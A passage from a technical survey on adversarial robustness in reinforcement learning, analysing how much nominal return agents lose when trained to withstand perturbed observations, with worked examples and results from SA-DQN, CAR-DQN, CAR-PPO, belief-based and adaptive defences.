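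Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. Its accuracy under attack also cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, 1 − δ. The two limits are equal at δ = 0.05, so the highest possible accuracy under attack is 95 per cent, and a classifier that reaches it has an ordinary accuracy of 95 per cent too. Full protection therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by almost five percentage points. More data or better training cannot prevent this loss, because the two classes overlap.

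In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real image classes overlap in this way. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that any two training images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack budget is 0.031, far less than half that distance. Networks trained to be robust still lost accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the training methods and to the networks' poor generalisation to new images.

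Other researchers changed the definition of robustness. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, counted a perturbation as an attack only if it left the correct label unchanged, according to a reference classifier. If the reference always picks the most probable label, it is also the best classifier under attack, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that a prediction should change along with the correct label. They therefore compared the prediction on a perturbed image with the label probabilities for that image, rather than for the original.

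In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Binghui Li, Jin and colleagues later proved that robust classification of new images can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even when the classes are well separated. This can happen even when a straight line or flat surface separates the classes, which makes ordinary classification easy.

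### What carries over to sequential decisions

Classification is a one-step decision problem in which the label is the action and a correct label earns a reward of 1. The example by Tsipras and colleagues therefore also shows that robustness can unavoidably reduce nominal return when an agent cannot observe everything that determines its reward. The result by Yang and colleagues also applies, with true states in place of training images and optimal actions in place of labels. If states that need different actions are more than 2ε apart, there is a robust policy that loses no nominal return, although training may not find it.

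The new definition by Suggala and colleagues closely resembles the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. Both exclude perturbations that would change the right answer, and under both, the ordinary optimum is robust. That robustness is not guaranteed when a real attacker or faulty sensor produces the excluded perturbations. The definition by Pang and colleagues is harder to transfer because it judges a prediction by the perturbed image, while the reward in an SA-MDP depends on the true state. For example, if a false GPS reading leads a car to turn into a wall, the reward reflects the crash, even if the turn was right for the reported position.

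Chen and colleagues make a related change for testing trained agents. They choose a tolerated loss and then look for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss within that limit, with a different budget for each state and coordinate. This shows where a policy is sensitive. A small loss under such a set is weak evidence that robustness in the task requires little sacrifice of nominal return, since the method shrinks the set wherever perturbations would do too much damage.

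In sequential decisions, confusing even rare states can cause large losses. If an attacker can confuse 2 per cent of the images a classifier receives, accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, because one mistake does not affect the next image. The docking robot, however, lost all its return from half the room because of an exceptional strip covering 2 per cent of the room.

Two features of sequential problems help the agent. First, a wrong action near a smooth boundary may lose almost no return, whereas a wrong label in image classification earns nothing however close the image is to the boundary. Second, an agent can use its history to separate states that look alike. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe a problem in which the attacker can make two states with opposite rewards look like each other but cannot disguise a third, which always leads to the first of the two. An agent that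 remembers seeing the third state knows where it is on the next step, whatever the attacker shows it. They expect that adding a fourth state would let the attacker make the agent less certain, so the value of this memory depends on how well the agent can tell the earlier states apart.

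## Trading nominal return for protection when states can be confused

If an attacker can make several states look alike, and no action is optimal in all of them, then no policy can earn the best nominal return from every state under attack. The agent's designer must then decide how much nominal return to give up for protection. Defences make this trade in different ways, and some lose nominal return without gaining any protection.

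### Making the policy vary less

An attacker can do little harm to an agent that acts almost the same way on every observation in B(s) as on s itself. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. It uses the total variation distance D_TV between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. By their Theorem 5,

$$\max_{s}\big[V(\pi,s)-W(\pi,s)\big] \;\le\; C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big), \qquad C = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

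where R_max is the size of the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 19,800 times R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no policy earns more than 100 times R_max, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005.

The left-hand side compares a policy's nominal return with its own worst-case return, so it is neither the attack loss nor the nominal cost. A constant policy, which acts the same way on every observation, has no gap between the two returns even if it earns nothing, as when it always plays A1 from S1 in the three-state example.

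Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary training objective but subtracted κ times a penalty for changing actions when the observation is perturbed. For an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty grows when some permitted observation makes a different action look better. For a robot with continuous actions, it grows with the distance between its action on s and its action on the worst permitted observation. The theorem does not determine κ. They tried values from 0.003 to 1 for one training algorithm and from 0.1 to 1,000 for another, depending on the task.

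Suppose the car on the road makes the correct turn with probability c on readings 0 and 2, and picks either turn with probability 1/2 on reading 1. Training maximises the car's nominal return minus the weight κ times the square of the largest total variation distance. With a budget of two metres, the attacker can swap readings 0 and 2, so that distance is 2c − 1. With a budget of one metre, it is c − 1/2.

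| Weight κ | Nominal return, 2 m | Worst-case return, 2 m | Nominal return, 1 m | Worst-case return, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

At two metres, the car gains as much worst-case return as it loses in nominal return. At one metre, it already has full protection, and a weight above 1 only lowers its nominal return. The penalty depends on how much the car's behaviour changes, whether or not the change is harmful.

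*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) reports a similar failure. Agents had to find gold and avoid a bomb on a continuous map while an attacker shifted the position they observed. Without an attack, an ordinary agent scored 156.5 and one trained with the smoothness penalty scored 20.8. Under a weak attack, they scored 128 and 46. The penalised agent did worse in both cases, although scores varied widely between episodes. Sun and Zheng suspect that the method's estimates of how far the network's output could change were too loose, and that training on true states prepared the agent badly for false ones. They also note that most perturbed positions on this map are still valid.

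### Capping the return given up

A designer could instead decide in advance how much nominal return to give up. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) looks for the most robust policy among those whose nominal return is within a fixed tolerance of the best. It builds on *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which developed algorithms that maximise one reward first and use a second reward only to choose among the policies that remain. The definition of nominal cost reverses this order by starting with the policies that have the best worst-case return.

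During training, the algorithm puts more weight on nominal return whenever the shortfall exceeds the tolerance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the most robust policy within the tolerance if the underlying training method finds the best nominal return. If that method finds only a local optimum, the guarantee also holds only locally.

Their definition of robustness involves random noise instead of an attacker. In each true state, the agent gets a false reading with fixed probabilities, and a policy is maximally robust if this noise does not lower its return. They describe four families of such policies, each containing the one before:

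- Constant policies, which are safe against any noise.
- Policies whose action probabilities stay the same when averaged over the noise. In the example of two corridors with exits at opposite ends, "right in one, left in the other" belongs here if the noise never mixes up the corridors.
- Policies whose actions may change under noise, but without any loss of value.
- Policies that also include harmful changes, but only in states the agent never visits.

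A designer can steer training towards the first family without knowing anything about the noise or the task. The larger families may contain policies with higher returns, but finding those policies requires knowing about the noise and, for the last two families, the task.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on small grid tasks with lava or moving obstacles, using a tolerance meant to keep about 99 per cent of the ordinary return. The scores below are medians over ten training runs.

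| Task | Noise in use | Ordinary agent | Smoothness penalty | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in lava | none | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gap in lava | uniform | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Crossing lava | none | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Crossing lava | uniform | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Moving obstacles | uniform | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The capped agents became much more robust, and their nominal return fell by at most 0.02. But they trained with the same kind of noise they were tested on, and random noise is much milder than an attacker. Noise would delay the docking robot for a few steps at the edge of its zone, while an attacker could hold it there forever.

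A cap limits how much nominal return the agent gives up but doesn't guarantee any protection. On the road with a two-metre budget, a tolerance of 0.01 can raise the worst-case return from 0 to at most 0.01. With a one-metre budget, the car can be fully protected without losing any nominal return. A method that steers it towards a constant policy would still lose the 0.01 without making the car any safer.

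### Acting for the worst state the history allows

Sun and Zheng's own defence is the cautious rule from the three-state example, in which the agent keeps a list M of possible true states and prepares for the worst of them. After each reading ŝ, it shortens the list and chooses an action as follows:

$$M' = \{s\in M : \hat{s}\in B(s)\}, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'}\;\min_{m\in M'} Q(m,a')$$

Finally, the agent replaces each state on the list with the states that the action could lead to. It uses the same cautious rule when it learns Q, so its estimate of future reward is also a worst case over a list of possible states.

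The rule works well only if the list is accurate. On the road with a one-metre budget, a reading of 0 can come from position 0 or from the traffic island at position 1. No episode starts on the island, so an accurate list contains only position 0. The car then turns left and loses nothing. If the island were on the list, both turns would have a lowest value of 0, and the rule would not determine which to take.

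On the continuous map, Sun and Zheng separated the effect of using history from that of caution. Under a strong attack, an agent that considered the worst state near its reading but ignored its history scored −71. An ordinary agent that used its history to guess its position scored 45.7, and an agent that did both scored 176. Without an attack, the full method scored 163, slightly more than the ordinary agent, so robustness did not reduce nominal return there.

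For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replaced the list with a diffusion model, a network that turns a perturbed screen back into plausible genuine ones. Without an attack, this agent scored 28.8 in Freeway and 19.9 in Pong, compared with 34 and 21 for an ordinary agent. A version with a faster diffusion model scored 31.2 and 20.8, so at least part of the loss comes from the method rather than the games. Sun and Zheng acknowledge the loss and conjecture that no fixed policy is best against every type of attack. That need not be true of these games, since one policy can be best against all permitted attacks if the genuine screens are far enough apart.

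They also prove that the loss under attack is at most proportional to ε if rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly between states. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, their bound is nearly 200 times the one that the Bellman optimal policy satisfies under the same assumptions, so it does not show that caution improves on that policy.

### Separating cautious learning from cautious acting

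The method is cautious both when it learns and when it acts, so Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two separately. They trained an ordinary agent, a fully cautious one, and a hybrid that gathered experience cautiously under attack but learned ordinary values. They then tested the values learned by the cautious agent and the hybrid, choosing actions with the cautious rule and with the ordinary one.

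The main test was a five-by-five grid. Each move gives a reward of -1, except that reaching the gold gives +10 and reaching the bomb gives -10. Either one ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 1,000 moves. The attacker can show the agent its true cell or one next to it. Each score under attack is an agent's lowest score across 21 trained attackers and the no-attack case, averaged over 500 training runs.

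| Learned values | Rule for acting | Return without attack | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 7.35 | −969 |
| Hybrid | ordinary | 7.45 | −950 |
| Hybrid | cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Cautious | ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Cautious | cautious | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from acting cautiously. Switching from the ordinary rule to the cautious one raised the lowest return in 90 per cent of runs with the cautious values and in 76 per cent with the hybrid's values. The hybrid with the ordinary rule did about as badly under attack as the ordinary agent, so experience of attacks was not enough to make it robust.

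The fully cautious agent lost a great deal of nominal return. Without an attack, it hit the limit of 1,000 moves in about 70 per cent of the episodes that Venkatesh and colleagues logged. In 268 of the 500 runs, its return was lower with true readings than under any of the attackers.

They attribute this to the list never becoming short enough. Even with true readings, it held 3.64 cells on average, and an action that is good in one of these cells may be poor in another. They suspect that an error of one cell is large for such a small map, but they have not tested this on a larger one.

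The length of the list cannot be the whole explanation. If the agent knows the exact Q* and its list leaves out the gold and the bomb, the cautious rule reaches the gold from every cell when the readings are true, and wastes at most one move. Until the agent reaches the top row, the rule scores moving up at least as high as any other action. In the top row, it scores moving towards the gold at least as high as any other action, though a single tie can make the agent waste one move against the wall. In the experiment, the list started with all 25 cells, including the gold and the bomb, although an agent in either would already have finished. Like the traffic island on the road, these two cells could make good and bad actions look equally poor. Errors in the learned values are another possible cause.

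The loss is also far larger than protection requires on this grid. The gold is in the top row, fourth column, and the bomb is in the bottom row of the same column. An agent could ignore its readings and move up four times, right three times and left once. The walls keep it on the grid, so it reaches the gold within eight moves from any cell, never touches the bomb and earns at least 3. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell except those two, this plan earns 5.1 on average, compared with 7.5 for the best policy with true readings. Full protection therefore requires giving up at most 2.4 in nominal return, whereas the cautious agent gave up almost 695.

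The same method did much better in the other two tasks. One was a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by half the length of a step. The other was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps.

| Task | No attack, ordinary | No attack, cautious | Attack, ordinary | Attack, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 grid | 7.35 | −687 | −969 | −744 |
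| Continuous grid | 4.08 | 3.67 | −18.1 | 1.3 |
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 300 | 459 |

The attacks differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable. On the continuous grid, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a new attacker against each agent. On CartPole, the attack tried 32 random perturbations at each step and used the most harmful one.

In both tasks, the agent used the known laws of motion to calculate a box that must contain the true state. Each new reading can shrink the box. History made a large difference on the continuous grid, where an agent without memory, which considered every state near the current reading, scored −0.55 with no attack and −28.2 under attack. Narrower uncertainty plausibly explains the smaller losses, but Venkatesh and colleagues did not report the size of the boxes.

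On CartPole, the cautious rule needed no special training. Using the ordinary agent's values unchanged, it scored 500 both without an attack and under the random search. But in a small test with attacks on the pole readings, doubling the budget reduced the cautious agent's lowest score from 500 to about 140. The loss on the continuous grid was not always small either. In an earlier test with three runs and a different training schedule, the cautious agent scored −3.14 without an attack, while the ordinary agent scored 4.46.

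Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the cautious rule only when the list is long or the two best actions have similar values. That would avoid needless caution and save computation, since the rule made each decision on CartPole about 34 times slower. It would not help when the history leaves the state uncertain, as on the road with a two-metre budget.

### Adapting to the attacker

A fixed policy has to accept the same compromise on every day, attacked or not. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, instead train several policies and let the agent learn from its rewards which one to use. At the start of each episode it picks a policy at random, and it gradually shifts the probabilities towards those that have earned more. If there are K policies and each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then over T episodes the agent's average return falls short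 of the best single policy in the set by at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

The agent doesn't need to know whether there is an attacker. On the road with a two-metre budget, suppose the car has one policy that follows the sensor and another that ignores it and tosses a coin. Over 800 journeys the bound is 0.083, so the car averages at least 0.917 if nobody attacks and at least 0.417 under attack. A single fully protected policy would earn 0.5 in both cases.

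Most of the loss in nominal return has disappeared, but only on average over many journeys. The car still takes wrong turns while it is learning, and an attacker who waits until it relies on its sensor can make the next few journeys fail. This may be acceptable when a mistake loses a little reward, but not when it causes a crash. For this reason, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object to a method that may need 800 runs against an attacker before it settles.

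Liu and colleagues add a policy to their set only if, against some attacker, it beats every mixture of the policies already there. The set may have to be very large, since they construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls at least 1/4 short of the best policy against some attacker. They also show that when regret is measured against every policy with memory, no algorithm can guarantee low regret at a rate polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof relies on an attacker who can swap states with very different rewards and transitions, and they note that it may not apply when nearby states behave similarly.

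Five policies were enough to improve on earlier defences for four simulated robots. The table compares these policies with WocaR, which trains a single policy using an estimate of its worst-case return.

| Robot | No attack, WocaR | No attack, adaptive | Strongest attack, WocaR | Strongest attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 | 3652 | 2579 | 2896 |
| Walker2d | 4156 | 6319 | 2722 | 5803 |
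| HalfCheetah | 6032 | 7095 | 4269 | 4411 |
| Ant | 5596 | 5769 | 3164 | 4312 |

The comparison has no undefended agent, so it does not measure how much nominal return the adaptive agents still gave up. The large gain for Walker2d, with and without an attack, suggests that earlier training had also missed better policies. Training the set of policies took Liu and colleagues about twice as long as training one robust policy.

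Belaire and colleagues want the agent to adapt within an episode. Their agent forms a belief β, which gives a probability to each true state that might lie behind the observation ŝ. It then estimates how much less it will earn than if the observation were true:

$$e(\hat{s},\beta) = R(\hat{s},a) - R(\beta,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(\hat{s}',\beta')\big]$$

Here R(β, a) is the average reward of action a over the belief, and ŝ′ and β′ are the next observation and belief. Training maximises ordinary reward minus λ times this estimate, so λ controls the trade-off between reward and protection, much like the weight on a smoothness penalty. Belaire and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true loss when the next observation has nearly the same distribution as it would if the current observation were accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and returns of up to 100, the two distributions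 must be within about 0.01 of each other in total variation for the guarantee to be informative.

Because the agent weighs states by their probability, it can be less cautious than one that always prepares for the worst, but the return this gains depends on its belief being right. Suppose the car on the road believes that its sensor is correct with probability p and otherwise swaps positions 0 and 2. Following the sensor then earns p on average, so the car follows it whenever p is above 1/2. It loses no return when there is no attack, but it earns nothing when an attacker swaps the positions.

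In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) adapt the attacker and leave the finished agent fixed. An attack that is harmless on open ground may make a narrow bridge impossible to cross, and an agent that never crosses learns nothing from trying. They therefore limit the attack's strength in each situation so that the agent can still recover a fraction α of the difference between the best return without an attack and the best return under the worst attack.

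This fraction also determines which risks the agent learns to avoid. To a good approximation, it switches to a safer action only if

$$\text{gain in worst-case return} \;>\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{loss in nominal return}$$

With α = 0.6, giving up one point of nominal return is worthwhile only if it raises worst-case return by more than 1.5 points. In tests on HalfCheetah, this α gave the best results over a range of attack strengths and a higher nominal return than training with attacks of random strength. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well against that strength but often poorly against others.

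Part of the nominal loss from earlier training was therefore avoidable, because the attacks were too strong for the agent to learn from. But Schott and colleagues adjust the attacks only during training, so the finished agent makes the same compromise whether or not anyone is attacking. On the road with a two-metre budget, giving up one point of nominal return raises worst-case return by exactly one point. By the rule above, a car trained with α = 0.6 would follow its sensor, keep its full nominal return and have no protection.

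## What trained agents show about the cost

Trained agents are better evidence for a small nominal cost than for a large one. The nominal cost compares the best policy overall with the best fully protected one, and training may find neither. An agent's score without an attack is a lower limit on the best nominal return. Its score under attack is only an upper limit on its own worst-case return. Suppose someone also proves that no permitted attack can push the agent's return below L. If the attacker may show the true state, then

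$$\text{nominal cost} \;\le\; \text{attack loss} \;\le\; \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu) - L$$

One agent that is robust to state perturbations and earns close to the best possible nominal return can show that robustness requires little loss of return. Agents that fail to do both, however many are trained, cannot show that a large loss is unavoidable, because a policy that does both may still exist.

### Four Atari games at one grey level

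In 2024, Li and colleagues compared five kinds of agent on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. All are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q* and take the action with the highest estimate. The standard agent came from Zhang and colleagues, who had trained it for 6 million steps. According to the paper, the other four started from this agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps. Over the first 4 million of these, the attacker's budget rose from zero to one grey level per pixel, or 1/255.

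Of the four defences, SA-DQN adds the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues to ordinary training. RADIAL adds a penalty for any overlap between the values the preferred action can take under perturbation and those the other actions can take. WocaR adds an estimate of the worst-case return, and CAR-DQN is designed to keep the largest violation of the Bellman equation small.

The scores below are averages over 50 episodes. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the pixels in ten small steps to change the action the network selects.

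| Game | Attack | Standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | no | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | yes | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | no | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | yes | 0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | no | 1317 | 1236 | 1342 | 1315 | 1350 |
| BankHeist | yes | 22 | 1232 | 1342 | 1312 | 1348 |
| RoadRunner | no | 41,492 | 46,372 | 46,224 | 43,686 | 49,398 |
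| RoadRunner | yes | 0 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 49,456 |

A second attack lowered CAR-DQN's average RoadRunner score to 47,526. Each of these averages has a standard error of about 1,100, so even that drop could be due to chance.

At this budget, some agents score about as well as the standard agent or better, and they lose almost nothing under the attacks tried on them. For Freeway, certificates provide stronger evidence. As in Pong, the share of SA-DQN's frames with a certificate rounds to 1.000, so an attacker can change almost none of its actions. Apart from rounding, its worst-case return therefore equals its nominal return of 30. No agent in the comparison scored above 34, and if that is close to the best possible score, full protection in Freeway lowers nominal return by at most about 4 points. CAR-DQN's score of 33.2 suggests that the true loss is below 1 point, but certificates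 cover only 98 per cent of its frames.

One loss in the same experiment is clearly due to training. The agents in the table learned from computed limits on what any permitted perturbation could do to the network. Li and colleagues also report versions trained by searching for harmful perturbations step by step. The SA-DQN agent trained this way scored 33,380 on RoadRunner without an attack, 8,100 below the standard agent, and 20,482 with one. The SA-DQN agent in the table did far better on both counts, so unless some untried attack would ruin its performance, robustness did not require losing those 8,100 points.

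Li and colleagues also trained CAR-DQN five times on each game and found that its scores with and without the attack were nearly the same throughout training. They take this as support for the consistency assumption. But the two scores match for any agent whose actions the attacker can't change, even one that plays badly. For example, when Li and colleagues made RADIAL's penalty stricter, the agent scored 3,992 on RoadRunner both without an attack and in all six attacked tests.

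Matching high scores are more informative, but they don't test the disputed case. One would expect them if the games' real screens differ too much for a perturbation of one grey level to make one look like another. In the three-state example, by contrast, the attacker can make all the states look alike.

### Why robust agents sometimes score higher

If a robust agent outscores a standard one when neither is attacked, the standard agent is not optimal. The standard RoadRunner agent was therefore at least 16 per cent short of the best possible score. Subtracting a robust agent's score from that of such a baseline does not give the nominal return lost to robustness, and the difference can even have the wrong sign.

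The simplest explanation for the higher scores is more training. CAR-DQN trained for 10.5 million steps in total, and the standard agent for 6 million. Li and colleagues also trained a DQN in the ordinary way, which keeps violations of the Bellman equation small on average, and it scored 43,795 on RoadRunner. If that agent had the same extra steps as CAR-DQN, extra training accounts for about 2,300 of the 7,900 points that CAR-DQN gained. The comparison among the defences may also be somewhat uneven. In the 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues write that they used the officially released SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that every agent continued from the same model for 4.5 million steps.

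The agents' training objective also differed from the score in the table. Li and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 and discounted later rewards, while the table reports total game points. This makes little difference in Pong and Freeway, where points come one at a time. In RoadRunner and BankHeist, an agent that was optimal under the training objective could still score lower than a suboptimal one.

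Penalizing an agent for changing its action when its observation changes slightly can help it learn, because the network treats similar observations alike and applies experience from one to another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust training can help in this way on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with 376 numbers in its state, which is usually hard to train. Their 2020 results were mixed. PPO and DDPG in the table are standard algorithms for training robots with continuous actions, and each score under attack is the lowest from any attack they tried.

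| Task | Algorithm | No attack, ordinary | No attack, robust | Attack, ordinary | Attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 5271 | 6401 | 884 | 4690 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 1870 | 4540 | 790 | 1986 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1487 | 2254 | 142 | 1820 |
| Inverted pendulum | DDPG | 1000 | 1000 | 92 | 1000 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3302 | 3128 | 606 | 1202 |
| Reacher | DDPG | −4.37 | −5.24 | −27.9 | −12.4 |
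| BankHeist | DQN | 1308 | 1235 | 56 | 1232 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Robust training raised the attack-free score in the first three rows and lowered it in the last four. For DDPG, each entry is from the agent with the median score under attack out of 11 training runs, so the attack-free scores are not medians. Scores also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1418 for the ordinary Walker2d agent.

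Later agents recovered most of the lost return. At the same budget, CAR-DQN scored about 1350 on BankHeist and 33.2 on Freeway, with and without the attack. On Hopper, an agent later trained with a different algorithm scored 3711 without an attack and 1652 under the strongest one, both higher than the robust DDPG agent's scores. The remaining loss is on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. The attack budget there was 1.5 per coordinate, compared with 0.05 to 0.3 for the other robots, so the attacker may have been able to make states that needed different actions look the same. A drop of 0.87 between two trained agents isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

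The largest loss of nominal return came from attacking the agent during training. When Zhang and colleagues did this on half of the training steps, a PPO agent for Hopper scored 174 without an attack, compared with 3168 for the ordinary agent. It also did worse under the strongest attack, scoring 42 while the ordinary agent scored 733.

### Larger budgets in RoadRunner

The agents trained to withstand pixel changes of one grey level do not always withstand larger ones. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN's score fell to 28,588 when the PGD attack could change each pixel by three levels, and to 15,592 at five levels. In Pong, it still won every point at five levels. These tests measure protection against attacks larger than those the agent was trained for, but not the effect of robustness on nominal return, because the size of the attack doesn't change how the agent plays without one.

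Training agents for the larger budgets is a better test. Li and colleagues did this for RoadRunner. The last column gives the lower of the scores under their two attacks.

| Method | Budget in training and attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 | 47,526 |
| CAR-DQN | 3/255 | 47,348 | 42,602 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 | 38,150 |
| RADIAL | 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 |
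| RADIAL | 3/255 | 34,656 | 34,374 |
| RADIAL | 5/255 | 35,160 | 34,592 |

At three and five levels, CAR-DQN's scores with and without an attack no longer coincide, and the attack lowers the score by about 10 per cent. The score without an attack is also 14 per cent lower at five levels than at one. One would expect this pattern if robustness required giving up more nominal return as the attacker gained power.

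For RADIAL, at least, that explanation fails for attacks of three levels. Under such an attack, the RADIAL agent trained for one level scored 42,036, while the agent trained for three scored 34,374. The agent trained for one level also scored 11,600 more without an attack. Training for three levels helped only against five levels, where the lower of the agent's two attacked scores was 27,926, compared with 23,248 for the agent trained for one. Li and colleagues blame the losses on RADIAL's penalty, which requires a safety margin between actions on top of loose estimates of what an attack can do.

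CAR-DQN's decline is harder to interpret, because no agent in the comparison beats its five-level version on both scores. Even at five levels, the attacker can make two screens look the same only if no pixel differs by more than ten levels. Moving a truck would probably change some pixel by more than that, which suggests that most of the decline comes from training.

### Simulated robots

Robots are a harder test than Atari games, because the best action can differ between nearby states. Li and colleagues adapted their method to PPO and called the result CAR-PPO. They attacked each agent in six ways, two of which train a separate attacker by reinforcement learning. The table gives each agent's lowest score across the six attacks.

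| Robot | Budget | No attack, PPO | No attack, CAR-PPO | Lowest under attack, PPO | Lowest under attack, CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3081 | 3711 | 79 | 1652 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4622 | 4755 | 336 | 4303 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5048 | 5053 | −213 | 4860 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5381 | 5029 | −3107 | 3099 |

The attack lowers CAR-PPO's score by 4 per cent on HalfCheetah, 10 per cent on Walker2d, 38 per cent on Ant and 55 per cent on Hopper. Without an attack, CAR-PPO matches or beats ordinary PPO on three of the robots and falls 6.5 per cent short on Ant. In the later study of four simulated robots, training against the strongest attacker lowered nominal return by 32 to 72 per cent. Since CAR-PPO loses at most 6.5 per cent, much of that loss probably came from the way those agents learned.

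Ant is the best candidate for a real trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 5367 there without an attack and 2355 with one, while CAR-PPO scored 5029 and 3099, so neither agent is better on both. An unavoidable trade-off would produce this pattern, but so could two imperfect agents.

The results depend heavily on the attack. One of the six, the maximal action difference attack, changes the agent's action as much as it can at each step, much as the Atari attacks try to make the agent abandon its preferred action. If Li and colleagues had used only this attack, CAR-PPO would have seemed almost unharmed on Hopper, with a return of 3473 instead of 1652, and ordinary PPO would have seemed robust on Walker2d, with 4507 instead of 336. For Atari, the 2024 comparison used no trained attackers, so the agents' true worst-case returns could be lower than the attacked scores in those tables.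 Zhang and colleagues tried a PGD attack with 50 steps instead of ten on their most robust Atari agents, and it lowered their scores no further. But more steps only make the attacker better at changing the current action, not at planning ahead.

Some scores rise under attack. CAR-PPO earned 5140 on HalfCheetah under one attack and 5053 without any. The worst-case return can't exceed the nominal return in this setting, so a difference of this size is either noise or a sign that the attack is weak.

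Changing one coefficient in training lowered CAR-PPO's score on HalfCheetah without an attack from 5053 to 3291. Published scores for the same method also differ between papers. WocaR's lowest scores on the four robots in Li and colleagues' tests were only 39 to 58 per cent of those that Liu and colleagues reported for the strongest attack in their study of adaptive defences. Different attacks, settings and training runs could all contribute to this difference. Nearly all the scores in this section come from researchers testing their own methods, and small gaps between methods deserve little weight.

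### What bounds on trained networks add

Theory can limit the damage to a particular network without relying on an attack. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, do this for networks from which they remove some of the weights. Let π be the original policy and π′ the pruned one. In slightly simplified notation, their bound is

$$\max_{\bar\pi} V(\bar\pi,\mu) - W(\pi',\mu) \;\le\; \Big[\max_{\bar\pi} V(\bar\pi,\mu) - V(\pi,\mu)\Big] + K S\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert + K L'\varepsilon$$

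The bracketed term is the nominal return the original policy already lacks. The middle term bounds the return lost to pruning, where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the removed weights and S is the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights. The last term bounds how much return an attack can remove from the pruned policy. L′, computed from the sizes of the weights, bounds how fast the network's output can change with its input, and K depends on the discount factor, the largest reward and the randomness of the policy.

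Removing weights can increase the middle term, while L′ can only fall. Pedley and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between performance and robustness. The trade-off is between two upper limits, and actual returns need not follow it. The limits are also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, Hopper's budget of 0.075 and random action noise with a standard deviation of 1, the last term is about 590 times L′ times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, no return exceeds 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative unless L′ is below about 0.17.

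The paper's title is also stronger than its theorem. Suppose a network copies its reading into two hidden units and subtracts one from the other. Its output is always zero, so no attack can change it. Removing one of the two connections lowers the computed limit, but it also makes the output equal to the reading, so the policy now follows observations it used to ignore.

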